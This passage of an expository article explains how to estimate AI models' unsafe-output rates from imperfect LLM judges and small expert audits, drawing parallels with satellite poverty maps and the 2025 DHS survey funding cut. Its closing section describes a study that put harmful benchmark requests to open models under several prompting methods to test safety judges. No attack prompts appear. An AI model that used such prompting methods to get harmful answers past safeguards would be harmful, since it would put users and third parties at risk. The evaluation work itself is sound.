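A developer could also use *maximum likelihood estimation*, which finds the failure rate, sensitivity and false alarm rate that together make the observed counts most likely. Chen and colleagues show that in large samples this is as precise as weighted PPI. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method but restricts the sensitivity and false alarm rate to ranges estimated from the audit, by default 75% intervals. This may introduce a small bias, but the estimates vary less.

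Knowing the judge's error rates in advance could help a lot, because most of the audit goes into estimating them. If the developer in the running example knew both rates exactly, the margin of error would fall from 1.1 points to about 0.5. But by Shen and colleagues' formulas, setting the false alarm rate one point too high lowers the estimated failure rate by about 0.9 points. An error of one point is typical when the rate is estimated from 490 safe outputs read by experts. Using a fixed false alarm rate would beat weighted PPI only if it was within about half a point of the true rate.

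Using ranges instead of single values is more cautious, and the gains are smaller. Shen and colleagues tested it on toxic comments and on answers from Alpaca-7B, an older language model, that people had labelled as safe or unsafe. The mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with weighted PPI and similar methods, equivalent to having about 10% more labels. Dividing the outputs into three groups by the judge's confidence and estimating separate error rates for each reduced the error by up to about 30%, equivalent to having 40% more labels. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

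The method does badly when failures are rare. Shen and colleagues' main simulations had failure rates of 40% to 60%, but an appendix includes a rate of 2%. With 100 labels and a judge whose sensitivity and specificity were both 70%, the typical error was 4.8 percentage points. Counting the failures among the 100 labels would have a typical error of 1.4 points. Even with a judge that was right 99% of the time, the method needed 100 labels to do slightly better than counting, and with 50 labels it did much worse. At a failure rate of 2%, more than a third of audits with 50 outputs contain no failures, so they provide no evidence about the judge's sensitivity.

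### Small audits

Weighted PPI can also do worse than the labels alone when the audit is small, because the developer has to estimate the weight from the same few labels. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated when this happens. If the scores and labels are normally distributed, the scores help only if their correlation with the labels is at least 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of labels. That threshold is 0.28 for 15 labels and 0.19 for 30, and a good wealth map easily exceeds both. Unsafe outputs aren't normally distributed, so these thresholds are only a rough guide for a judge.

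Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives practical rules for such cases and a software package, evalstats. The package requires at least 15 human labels for each model or condition, and Arawjo recommends 30. The squared correlation should be at least 0.4, which gave an average label-saving factor of about 1.6 in simulations. Arawjo considers the judge not worth using if the squared correlation is below 0.2. The package pulls the weight toward a more stable value to reduce the risk from a bad estimate.

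The judge in the running example is just above the lower limit. But 30 labels would be far too few to measure a failure rate of 2%, because more than half of such audits would contain no unsafe outputs. If the judge also flagged none of the 30 outputs in such an audit, it would agree perfectly with the experts, and PPI would treat it as infallible. Arawjo suggests adding two invented cases to the labels when agreement is perfect, one false alarm and one miss, so that the correction allows for some error. This makes the estimate less overconfident, but the audit still contains no real failures.

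Small audits work better for scores that vary from case to case. In one of Arawjo's tests, six language models graded 860 student essays on four topics, and he averaged their grades. Trained raters had also graded all the essays, and their grades did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). The models' grades agreed with the raters' fairly well, with a weighted kappa of 0.66, but differed clearly between topics (p = 0.0002). After a PPI correction with 30 human grades per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Arawjo redrew the 30 essays per topic 300 times. The corrected analysis reported a false difference in 3.7% of draws, as often as an analysis of the human grades alone, while the uncorrected analysis reported one every time.

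A judge that agrees even better with people can be just as misleading. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point scales, the risk of a false finding from uncorrected scores was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. A judge with little random error but a slight bias gives precise but wrong estimates, so the bias shows up as a statistically significant difference.

The number of expert labels a developer needs depends on the precision required. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of labels needed with a given number of proxy scores, and warns that counting proxy scores as real labels makes studies too small. In the running example, a margin of error of half a percentage point would take about 3,000 expert labels without the judge and 2,500 with it. At 15 minutes per label, the judge saves about 125 hours of expert time. Scoring all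 10,000 outputs costs around $1,000, so even a factor of 1.3 can be worth paying for.

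## Choosing which cases the experts should examine

In the audits so far, the experts read outputs drawn at random. In the running example, they therefore spend 93% of their time on outputs that the judge has not flagged, and only one in 467 of those is unsafe. The judge saves few labels when it is used only in the final calculation, but it can save more if it also helps choose which outputs the experts read. Poverty researchers have the same choice when they decide where to send interviewers.

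### Surveying where the map is undecided

Pettersson and colleagues propose that interviewers visit only the neighbourhoods whose range of likely wealth crosses the poverty line, and that the ministry rely on the map for the rest. Their method for setting the ranges, Conformalized Thresholding, lets the ministry choose separate limits for classifying poor neighbourhoods as not poor and for the reverse mistake.

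The map can wrongly clear a poor neighbourhood only if the low end of that neighbourhood's range is above the line. The researchers therefore take surveyed neighbourhoods that are below the line, leaving out any used for training, and calculate how far above the line each low end is, with a negative figure if it is below. Suppose there are 99 such neighbourhoods and the limit is 5%. The researchers sort the 99 figures, take the 95th from the bottom, and subtract it from the low end of every range on the map. If a new poor neighbourhood comes from the same population, its figure is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when added to the other 99. The map clears it only if its figure is among the five highest, so the chance of that mistake is 5%.

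They correct the high ends in the same way, using surveyed neighbourhoods that are above the line and that the first step didn't clear. With a poverty line at 20 points on the wealth index and a limit of 5% for each mistake, the results were:

| Method | Poor neighbourhoods wrongly cleared | Other neighbourhoods wrongly counted as poor | Neighbourhoods decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best estimate | 20.1% | 13.3% | 100% |
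| Uncorrected ranges | 2.7% | 0.4% | 46.5% |
| Ranges corrected to contain the true wealth | 0.9% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| Conformalized Thresholding | 5.0% | 5.0% | 69.3% |

The usual correction is too cautious for this purpose because it counts a range of 50 to 70 as an error if the true figure is 75, even though the neighbourhood is far above the poverty line either way. Conformalized Thresholding does not count such errors. The uncorrected ranges were also wrong less often than the ministry allows, so the method can narrow them and decide more cases.

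Interviewers would visit 307 of 1,000 neighbourhoods. Among the rest, about 18 poor neighbourhoods would miss out on aid and 32 that are not poor would receive it by mistake, compared with 70 and 86 if the ministry relied on the best estimates alone. The limits hold only on average, so the mistakes could cluster in one kind of place, such as poor districts of rich cities.

A developer could use the same method with a judge that gives scores, but a limit of 5% requires at least 20 labelled cases of each kind. In the running example, an audit of 500 random outputs contains only about ten unsafe ones.

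### Paying for surveys out of the aid budget

Every survey uses money that the ministry could have given to a poor neighbourhood. Pettersson and colleagues extend their method to take this into account and call the result SAFE, for "Screen And Follow up with Error control". The ministry first sets the share of eligible neighbourhoods it is willing to leave out, which fixes the correction to the low ends. SAFE then tries 101 settings for the other mistake, from paying every neighbourhood that the first step didn't clear to surveying all of them. It keeps the setting with the highest estimated value of

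aid per recipient = (budget − cost of surveys) / number of neighbourhoods receiving aid

The researchers simulated this in 17 countries, each time using a map model trained only on other countries. The poorest quarter of neighbourhoods were eligible, surveying a neighbourhood cost 100, and the budget was 100 times the number of neighbourhoods. They compared SAFE with paying everyone and with surveying everyone. Both alternatives could leave out neighbourhoods at random to match the exclusion limit.

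With a limit of 10%, paying everyone else gives each neighbourhood 111. Surveying everyone else uses nine tenths of the budget, which leaves 44 for each eligible neighbourhood. A ministry that already knew which neighbourhoods were eligible could pay each one 444. On average, SAFE delivered more aid per eligible neighbourhood than either simple strategy at every limit from 0 to 30%, and as the limit rose, it came closer to the amount a ministry with perfect knowledge could deliver.

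The advantage depends on the budget, which in this simulation was just enough to survey every neighbourhood, with nothing left for payments. With ten times as much money and no exclusions, surveying every neighbourhood would leave 3,600 for each eligible one, while perfect knowledge without a survey would leave 4,000. No targeting method could then improve on a full survey by more than about 11%.

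### Counting each audit by its chance of selection

A ministry has to decide about each neighbourhood, but a developer who wants to know a failure rate needs only an average. The experts can then look more often where the judge is likely to be wrong, provided the calculation allows for it. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, developed this approach, and Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, adapted it to AI evaluation. Their estimate is

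average over all outputs of [*G* + (*H* − *G*) × *A*/π]

where π is an output's chance of an audit, and *A* is 1 if the experts audit it and 0 if they don't. An error that had a one-in-ten chance of coming to light counts ten times, to stand for the nine like it that nobody saw.

Suppose the experts audit 204 of the 670 flagged outputs and 296 of the 9,330 unflagged ones. A flagged output has a 30% chance of being audited, so each error found there counts as 3.3 errors. An unflagged output has a 3.2% chance, so each error found there counts as 31.5. On average, the experts find 149 false alarms, which represent 490, and 0.63 misses, which represent 20. Subtracting 490 from the judge's 670 flags and adding 20 gives the true total of 200 unsafe outputs.

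Without the weights, the same audit would be badly misleading. The judge and the experts agree on only 70% of the audited outputs, although they agree on 94.9% of all outputs. The judge's sensitivity would appear to be 99% instead of 90%, because the audit includes few of the outputs where misses occur.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) handles this problem by grouping responses by the judge's verdict and other variables, then sampling a quota from each group. It doesn't report overall accuracy, which would have mostly reflected the quotas, and it uses the human ratings to correct the rates calculated from the judge's verdicts. The raters never saw those verdicts, a precaution that matters more in this kind of audit because an expert who knows that an output was flagged may look harder for a problem.

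### How often to audit

Angelopoulos and colleagues work out how to get the most precise estimate from a budget that covers both the judge and the experts. If every output has the same chance of an audit, the best rate is

rate = √[(judge's cost / expert's cost) × MSE / (variance of *H* − MSE)]

where MSE is the judge's mean squared error, the average of (*H* − *G*)². Experts should audit more when they are cheap or the judge is inaccurate. If the MSE is nearly as large as the variance of *H*, or larger, the formula no longer applies, and the best plan is to have experts audit everything and leave out the judge.

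In the running example, if the developer treats each flag as a certain failure, the judge makes 510 mistakes in 10,000 outputs and its MSE is 0.051. That is higher than the variance of *H*, 0.0196, so the developer should audit everything. If the developer instead counts a flagged output as 27% unsafe and an unflagged one as 0.2% unsafe, the true shares, the MSE falls to 0.015. An expert's 15 minutes cost $25 at $100 an hour, compared with ten cents for the judge. The best fixed audit rate is then 12%, and the developer spends 17% less than with experts alone for the same precision.

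The saving is larger if the audit rate can vary between outputs. Let *u* be the judge's expected squared error on a particular output. Auditing that output with probability π adds a cost proportional to π and leaves an uncertainty proportional to *u*/π. Their sum is smallest when π is proportional to √*u*, so an output with four times the expected squared error should have twice the chance of an audit, up to 100%.

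Once the flags are converted to probabilities, *u* is 0.196 for a flagged output and 0.0021 for an unflagged one. The first is about 92 times as large, so its square root is 9.6 times as large. At the same prices, the experts should audit 42% of flagged outputs and 4.4% of unflagged ones. The developer then gets the same precision as with experts alone at 30% of the cost, including the judge's fees.

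### Flagged and unflagged outputs

Often the developer can't choose the budget, and the experts simply have time for 500 audits. The developer can split the outputs into flagged and unflagged, draw a random sample from each group, and weight each group's failure rate by its share of all outputs. Statisticians call this *stratified sampling*. The best split gives each group audits in proportion to its size times its standard deviation:

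- flagged: 0.067 × 0.443 = 0.030
- unflagged: 0.933 × 0.046 = 0.043

About 41% of the audits should therefore go to the flagged outputs, which make up only 6.7% of all outputs. The variance per audit is the square of the sum, 0.0053, compared with 0.0196 for random audits without the judge. Those random audits would need about 3.7 times as many labels for the same precision.

| Share of 500 audits on flagged outputs | Flagged and unflagged outputs audited | 95% margin of error (percentage points) |
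|---|---|---|
| 7%, as in the population | 34 and 466 | 1.09 |
| 18% | 91 and 409 | 0.75 |
| 41% | 204 and 296 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 250 and 250 | 0.66 |
| 90% | 450 and 50 | 1.23 |

Putting anywhere from about a fifth to a half of the audits on flagged outputs works well, so the developer doesn't need to find the best split exactly. But putting 90% of them there is no better than ignoring the judge and auditing at random, because it leaves only 50 labels for the other 9,330 outputs.

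These margins are less reliable than they look, because they assume that the estimate follows a bell curve. Even with the best split, slightly more than half of all audits will find no unsafe output among the 296 unflagged ones. The estimate is then about 1.8%, which is close to the truth, but the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the judge missed no more than about 90 unsafe outputs in all, when the true number is 20.

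The gain also depends on failures being rare. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on 8,000 questions from a multiple-choice test, of which it answered 80.5% correctly. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.46 percentage points when they sampled each group in proportion to its size, and 2.41 with the best possible split. Sampling equal numbers from each group gave an error of 4.56 points, worse than the roughly 2.8 expected from random sampling, because most answers were in one group and it received too few labels.

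The best split helps so little there because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no label changes slowly when the failure rate is in the middle of its range. It is 0.50 for a group with 50% failures and 0.40 for one with 20%, but only 0.046 for one with 0.2%. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) also finds modest gains in an example with two groups of equal size. A judge's scores explained 80% of the variation in the first group and 10% in the second, and reviewing the groups at different rates saved at most 12.9% of the human reviews. If the labels vary equally in both groups, the unexplained standard deviation is only about twice as large in the second group as in the first, whereas the ratio for the flagged and unflagged outputs is nearly ten.

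### Why the factor-two limit doesn't apply

A saving of 3.7 is consistent with the factor-two limit that Dorner and colleagues proved, which covers the judge in the running example. Their proof assumes that the experts label a random sample and that the developer uses the judge's scores only afterwards, by combining them with the labels. Under that assumption, this judge has a label-saving factor of 1.3.

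Sampling flagged and unflagged outputs separately uses the judge's verdicts to help choose which outputs the experts audit. Auditing a flagged output reduces the uncertainty much more than auditing an unflagged one, but a random sample contains few flagged outputs. Nearly all of the gain comes from auditing more flagged outputs and fewer unflagged ones. Within each group, the judge gives every output the same verdict, so it can't further reduce the number of expert labels needed.

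Dorner and colleagues point out that their theorem covers only uniform sampling. They also tested a version of prediction-powered inference with stratified samples, and found that for the strongest models it rarely did more than twice as well as stratified sampling without a judge's scores. Their baseline already included the benefit of stratification, so this result doesn't conflict with the factor of 3.7.

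A judge model can help choose which answers experts should read even if it can't replace them. Choi and colleagues had eight models check one another's answers on two tests, giving 56 pairs per test. They asked whether the Rogan-Gladen correction, which adjusts for a judge's error rates, would need fewer human labels than an audit of random answers. It did for six pairs on a text test, with a saving factor of 1.45 at best, and for none on a test with images. The comparison favoured the judges, because it assumed that people could find the right mix of correct and incorrect answers for measuring the judges' error rates without extra work. The models' stated confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy, differing from it by almost 60 points in the worst case. It could still be used to group answers, because random sampling within each group keeps the estimate unbiased even if the confidence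 is inaccurate.

### Starting without labels

The developer needs to know where the judge makes mistakes to set the best audit rates, but learning this requires labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this the "cold-start" problem and tested two ways around it.

One option is to borrow the audit rates from an earlier evaluation. The researchers estimated how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena, and set the rates using comparisons between other models. Variable rates needed about 40% of the budget that expensive ratings alone would need to reach a typical error of five percentage points. In a version of the data with only the easiest and hardest comparisons, they needed about 50%. The expensive rater in this test was a majority vote of ten evaluations by Gemini 1.5 Flash. The cheap rater was a small model trained to imitate that vote, and a human expert would probably be harder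 to predict.

The other option is to label the first 200 cases regardless of the judge's output and calculate the rates from those. This also gave consistent improvements, but smaller ones. It is worthwhile only when the developer wants an estimate much more precise than a typical error of five points, since 100 random labels are always enough to achieve that error.

On a set of questions with human labels, varying the rate of expert review from case to case improved little on the best fixed rate. The cheap rater was fairly good on average, but its estimates of its own uncertainty hardly differed between cases. Rates based on its actual errors often did much better than rates based on those estimates, so a rater with more accurate uncertainty estimates could improve the results a lot.

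In the running example, 200 random audits contain about 13 flagged outputs, four of them unsafe, which is enough to estimate roughly how many flags are correct. But two out of three such samples contain no unsafe output that the judge missed. A developer who followed the square-root rule literally would then estimate an error of zero for unflagged outputs and never audit them again. Borrowed rates make this mistake less likely, and they don't have to be accurate. Outdated information about the judge makes the audit less efficient, but the estimate remains unbiased as long as the developer records each output's actual chance of being audited.

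Developers may also have several judges at different prices. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* shows how to divide a budget among these judges and an expensive measurement. Its method had lower errors than existing methods in three evaluations of language models. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues, addresses a related problem in which how noisy each judge is on each case isn't known in advance. Their algorithm estimates this noise as it spends the budget.

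### When the judge is confidently wrong

An overconfident judge can make a targeted audit worse than a random one. Suppose the developer trusts the judge so much that each unflagged output has only a 0.1% chance of being audited, and the experts read about nine of these outputs. In 98% of audits, they find no missed failures, and the estimated failure rate is around 1.8%. In the other 2%, they find one, which counts as 1,000 failures and raises the estimate by ten percentage points. The estimate is still correct on average, but no developer audits the same outputs many times.

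Li, Zrnic and Candès observed this problem in real data in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025). They used a survey taken after the 2020 US presidential election to estimate how many people approved of Joe Biden's political messaging, and collected answers mainly from people whose views were hard for a model to predict. When they had trained the model on little data, the estimate was less precise than one from a random sample. Confidence intervals were also often wide when they used GPT-4o's stated confidence to choose which texts humans would label.

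Their remedy is a compromise between targeted and random rates:

new rate ∝ (targeted rate)^(1−ρ) × (random rate)^ρ

With ρ = 0 the audit is fully targeted, and with ρ = 1 it is random. The researchers assume that their estimates of the judge's errors are wrong by a certain amount, and choose the ρ that gives the smallest variance in the worst case. When they had few labels for estimating the errors, the method stayed close to random sampling, and it moved toward targeting as labels accumulated. In their experiments, it was almost never worse than either extreme. In the running example, ρ = 0.5 puts 18% of the audits on flagged outputs. The table shows that the margin of error is then 0.75 points, which keeps most of the gain from targeting.

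Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, let the data determine how steeply the audit rate should rise with the judge's uncertainty. They tested this on chest X-rays by comparing how common an enlarged heart is in patients over and under 40, and the result was as precise as one from nearly three times as many labels on randomly chosen X-rays. Their method also accounts for what the labels will be used to estimate. A comparison between two groups depends heavily on the smaller group and on rare outcomes, so these need more labels than they would for an overall average. The same applies when a developer wants to know whether a new model is safer than the old one, and not just their combined failure rate.

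### Why every case needs a chance of an audit

All of these methods require every output, including those the judge rates as perfectly safe, to have a known, nonzero chance of being audited. If some outputs have no chance of being audited, the judge's errors on them never enter the calculation, and no weight can correct for that.

Suppose the experts read all 670 flagged outputs and nothing else. They find that 180 are unsafe, so they know how many flags are correct but not how many of the other 9,330 outputs are unsafe. If all of those are safe, the failure rate across all 10,000 outputs is 1.8%, and if all are unsafe, it is 95.1%. Choi and colleagues give a general formula for such limits, which don't get narrower if the experts reread the flagged outputs more carefully.

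| Quantity | What labels on all 670 flagged outputs establish |
|---|---|
| Share of flags that are correct | 27% |
| Failure rate | between 1.8% and 95.1% |
| Sensitivity | between 2% and 100% |
| Specificity | between 0% and 95% |

Nobody would believe that 95% of the outputs are unsafe, but the audit would not reveal an ordinary error either. Its results would be the same whether the judge missed 20 failures or 400, although the failure rate would be 2% in the first case and 5.8% in the second. Statisticians call this problem *verification bias*. It also occurs in medicine when doctors biopsy only patients who screen positive, because they never learn how many cancers the test missed.

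The condition also matters when researchers choose the test situations themselves. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) presents a way to measure very rare failures by generating more of the inputs on which a model tends to fail. Each round of tests shifts the next one toward inputs that have produced failures, and the final estimate weights each input by how common it would normally be. The search could miss a kind of failure that never appeared in the early rounds, so the method always includes some inputs from the original distribution. This also prevents any single failure from getting an enormous weight.

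SAFE does not meet the condition, because interviewers never visit the neighbourhoods that the map has cleared. Its limit on wrongly excluded neighbourhoods depends entirely on the earlier calibration survey. If the map began to overlook more poor neighbourhoods, the follow-up surveys would not reveal it. A ministry could fix this by sending some of its interviewers to a random sample of cleared neighbourhoods.

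## Using a calibration in a new country, a new year or on a new model

SAFE's guaranteed limit on wrongly excluded neighbourhoods holds only while new neighbourhoods resemble those in the calibration survey. Statisticians call this assumption *exchangeability*. Cases are exchangeable if every order of them is equally likely, so nobody could use their statistical properties to tell the calibration cases from the new ones. The proxy's errors on the calibration cases then predict its errors on the new ones. When experts audit a random sample of a model's outputs, the random draw guarantees exchangeability with the rest of those outputs, but not with the outputs of the next version, which may write in a different style. Similarly, a 2016 survey of Malawi gives no guarantee for Mozambique, or for Malawi ten years later, when metal roofs may have become cheaper. A calibration can go out of date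 in this way even if nobody reacts to the measurement.

### Leaving a country out

Researchers can test how well a map would work in a new country by training it on other countries and comparing its predictions with a survey they held back. Yeh and colleagues got their average of 70% for 23 African countries this way. The map explained at least half of the variation between villages in every country, and often more than 80%. For district averages the figure was 83%, because the errors for individual villages partly cancel out. If a 24th country were exchangeable with these 23, there would be a one-in-24 chance that the map did worse there than in all the others, so it would very probably explain at least half of the variation there too.

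A country outside Africa may not be exchangeable with the African countries. Marty and Duhaut also tested each country with a model trained on all the others, but their 59 countries were not all African, and their lowest figure was 14%. They used different data and methods, so the choice of countries may not be the only reason for that figure. The test also requires a survey of the left-out country to compare with. According to *Poverty Mapping*, surveys are often sparse where deprivation is most severe, so the test can't include many of the places where an aid agency most needs a map.

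Yeh and colleagues report r², the usual score for these tests, which ignores any error that is the same for every village. Suppose four villages have a wealth index of 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the map predicts 20, 30, 40 and 50. Then r² is 1, but R² is only 0.2. With a poverty line at 25, two villages are poor, but the predictions put only one of them below the line.

Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026), in *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, found signs of this problem. They trained their model, Tempov, first on three million pairs of satellite images, each showing one place in two different seasons, and then on surveys. In countries left out of the survey training, r² stayed above 0.65, but the researchers caution that the absolute level of wealth is harder to get right across borders. *Strengths and limitations of relative wealth indices derived from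 big data* explains that the index in Chi and colleagues' map can only compare places within the same country, so the map avoids this difficulty. That makes it useful to a government ranking its own districts, but not to a donor deciding which of two countries is poorer.

### Towns and villages

A map can also fail inside the country where researchers calibrated it, if they use it on only part of that country. In *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023) trained a separate model for each of ten countries, including Kenya, India, Peru and the United States. They trained each model on three quarters of the surveyed places and tested it on the rest.

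| Places compared | Rank correlation with surveyed wealth, range over ten countries |
|---|---|
| Whole country | 0.71 to 0.83 |
| Urban places only | 0.51 to 0.74 |
| Rural places only | 0.40 to 0.82 |

In every country, the correlation fell by more than 0.09 among urban places, rural places or both. Much of the national accuracy seems to come from distinguishing towns from villages, since towns are usually richer. In eight of the countries, a model that predicted only whether a place was urban ranked places by wealth almost as well as a model trained on wealth, with a rank correlation 0.07 to 0.26 lower. A city government that wants to find its poorest neighbourhoods should therefore expect much lower accuracy than the national figure.

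In all ten countries, the predictions were too low for towns and too high for the countryside, as shrinkage would produce. But errors in the rankings, which decide who gets aid when money is limited, varied in direction by country. The models ranked rural places as too poor in Nigeria, the Philippines and the United States, and as too rich in Kenya, India, Colombia, Mexico and other countries. Correcting Nigeria's rankings with the error measured in Kenya would therefore make them worse.

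Aiken and colleagues tried two corrections using data from the same country. One shifted the average predictions for towns and for the countryside to match the surveys. The other divided aid between towns and the countryside in proportion to how many of the poor places each contained. Both helped in some countries, but they depend on reliable information about which places are urban, which becomes outdated as towns grow.

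### Levels and changes

Many users want to know whether places have become richer or poorer, and a map that predicts levels of wealth well may predict changes poorly. In Yeh and colleagues' data, night lights alone predicted the level of wealth almost as well as the full model did, so a test on levels would not have revealed how poorly they predicted changes. Daytime images explained 15% of the variation in changes between surveys and night lights less than 1%, because the lights hardly changed at the surveyed places.

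Part of the difficulty is the survey noise discussed earlier. Yeh and colleagues did better when they built an index directly from changes in what each household owned, instead of subtracting one wealth index from another. Their model then explained 35% of the variation between villages and up to 50% between districts.

Zheng and colleagues had better data from full censuses of Malawi (2008 and 2018) and Mozambique (2007 and 2017), which recorded assets in the same places twice.

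| R² for Tempov | Malawi | Mozambique |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth in a given year, trained on full censuses | 0.85 to 0.87 | 0.73 to 0.74 |
| Change over ten years, trained on full censuses | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Change over ten years, trained on the later census and 5% of the earlier one | 0.31 | 0.29 |

Tempov is much better at measuring change than the models that Zheng and colleagues compared it with, some of which did little better than guessing. But its best results require two full censuses, and a country's change in wealth could then be measured from the censuses alone. Tempov explains less than a third of the variation when it has few labels from one of the two years.

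Old data can also lose accuracy at very different speeds in different countries. When Zheng and colleagues used the earlier census to predict the later one, R² was 0.42 in Malawi and −0.71 in Mozambique. A negative value means that the old figures did worse than assigning every place the new average. A general rise in wealth lowers R² even if the order of places stays the same, so Mozambique's ranking may have changed less than the negative value suggests.

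Sudden crises are harder still. A World Bank blog post on predicting poverty from household characteristics explains that housing, education and possessions barely change in a crisis, even if living standards fall sharply. The model gets the same inputs as before, so it predicts the same poverty rate. A more sophisticated algorithm can't help, because the inputs don't contain information about the fall. Satellite images of roofs probably have the same weakness.

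Nobody can check a predicted change without a later survey. *Transfer Learning for Socioeconomic Estimation in Forced-Displacement Settings* (2026) presents a model that can produce new estimates whenever new images arrive, including for South Sudan. Its developers tested it on places left out of training, but they had no later surveys to check its predicted changes against. They recommend using the estimates to decide where to send people to look, not as official poverty figures.

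### What happened to the surveys

The surveys behind most of these maps nearly stopped in 2025. That February, the US government ended its support for the DHS programme. Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* reports that the government terminated a $236.8 million contract meant to run from 2024 to 2029, halting more than two dozen surveys in progress.

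The programme survived on a smaller scale. In July 2025, the DHS Program received a three-year emergency grant from the Gates Foundation to keep its data available, finish some surveys and start new ones in selected countries. PRB puts the grant at $39 million and says Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. By May 2026, the programme had released six new datasets within six months and had 15 surveys under way. Some countries pay for their surveys from other sources, while others are still looking for money. The Gates grant ends in 2028, and a United Nations task force plans to report on long-term solutions in March 2027.

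The maps by Pettersson and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues both use labels from these surveys. Satellites will keep taking pictures whatever happens to the programme, so researchers can keep publishing a new map every year. A map for 2030 could look as detailed as one for 2020, but without fresh surveys nobody would know how accurate it was.

Which countries have surveys may also change. One speaker at the meeting PRB describes warned that if the programme breaks up into separate national efforts, better-resourced countries will carry on and others will drop out. The surveyed countries would then resemble the unsurveyed ones less than they do now, and left-out-country tests would become a poorer guide to how well a map works in the unsurveyed countries, which depend on it.

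However, a few new labels can help a lot. When Zheng and colleagues trained Tempov on an old survey and applied it to a later year, accuracy fell, but it recovered quickly after they added 5% of the later census. In another test, Tempov with 144 surveyed places in Malawi matched competing models given ten times as many. The 5% figure is somewhat optimistic for a country that can afford only a survey, because a census averages all the households in each place, while a survey interviews about 26. Still, a cheap survey of a few hundred randomly chosen places would help a great deal in updating a map.

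### When the failure rate changes and the judge doesn't

A developer can work out which parts of an AI judge's old calibration are still valid. Suppose the experts in the running example had audited an earlier version of the model that failed 20% of the time. Out of 10,000 outputs, the judge flagged 1,800 of the 2,000 unsafe ones and 400 of the 8,000 safe ones, so 82% of its 2,200 flags were correct.

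The new version fails 2% of the time. The judge is as good as before, but only 27% of its 670 flags are now correct, because there are fewer unsafe outputs to catch and more safe ones to flag by mistake.

The table shows what happens if the developer applies information from the old audit to the new version. For simplicity, it assumes the old audit was large enough to measure everything exactly.

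| What the developer carries over | Old value | Estimate for the new version (true rate 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| The failure rate itself | 20% | 20% |
| What a verdict means | 82% of flagged and 2.6% of unflagged outputs are unsafe | 7.9% |
| The judge's average error, as in PPI | 2 points too high | 4.7% |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 90% and 95% | 2.0% |

The judge's raw figure is 6.7%, so assuming a flag means the same thing in the new data is worse than making no correction. Only the Rogan-Gladen correction, which uses sensitivity and specificity, gives the right answer. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation that kept the true rate in the new data at 50% and varied the rate in the calibration data between 25% and 75%. Whenever the two rates differed, every method was biased except the one based on sensitivity and specificity.

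Which parts of a calibration carry over depends on why the old cases differ from the new ones. If the developer had deliberately audited extra flagged outputs from the same version, the share of correct flags would still be right, but the sensitivity calculated from the audited outputs would be wrong, as in the audit of 204 flagged and 296 unflagged outputs.

### What has to stay the same

Rambachan and colleagues make a similar argument about satellite images. It relies on the direction of causation, which runs from burning a field to how the field looks from above. If the same satellite photographs fields in two districts, burned fields should look much the same in both, even if farmers in one district burn far more of them. Researchers can therefore reuse in one district what they learned in the other about how burned and unburned fields look, but not the chance that a field with a given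 appearance has burned, because that also depends on how common burning is.

When the outcome is yes-or-no and each image is reduced to a flag or no flag, their formula amounts to dividing the difference in flagged share by the slope from the Rogan-Gladen correction. In the running example, the flagged share falls from 22% to 6.7%, a drop of 15.3 points. Dividing that by the slope of 0.85 gives the true improvement of 18 points. Rambachan and colleagues prove that PPI can be biased when the labels come from a different sample, because it implicitly assumes that an image means the same thing in both samples.

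The assumption about appearance can also fail. Rambachan and colleagues consider it most plausible when the satellite, season, soil and land use are all similar. It seems less safe for wealth than for fire, because a burned field is dark almost anywhere, but families with the same wealth index might have thatched roofs in one country and iron roofs in another.

The same can happen with a judge, even if nobody changes it. Suppose five sixths of the old model's unsafe outputs were blatant, and the judge caught 98% of those but only half of the subtle ones, for an overall sensitivity of 90%. If the developer then cuts the failure rate to 2% by eliminating the blatant failures, the 200 unsafe outputs left among 10,000 are all subtle. The judge still catches half of the subtle ones, so it catches 100 and its overall sensitivity falls to 50%. It flags 590 outputs in total, including 490 safe ones,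 and correcting with the old error rates gives a failure rate of 1.1%, about half the true rate.

This is likely to be common, because developers tend to fix the failures they can find. Experts can reduce the problem by recording what kind of failure they found, so that the developer can estimate sensitivity for each kind. That doesn't help with kinds of failure the old model never produced. Training a model on the judge's scores can also change the judge's error rates, as a later section discusses.

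### Four judges on four models

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) is the largest direct test of whether judges work outside the conditions in which they were first validated. The researchers put 100 harmful requests from a standard benchmark to four open models, ranging in size from Gemma-3-1B to Qwen-3-32B, using five prompting methods that included asking directly. They compared people's verdicts on the answers with those of four judges from 2024: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and the HarmBench classifier.

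People scored 6,642 answers from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, full compliance. A score of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 of the answers, and paid workers labelled the other 4,272 after passing a quiz of ten examples. In a check of 90 assignments, the researchers agreed with 95% of the workers' verdicts. As in the AI Security Leaderboard, the labels show whether the model complied, not whether the instructions it gave would work.

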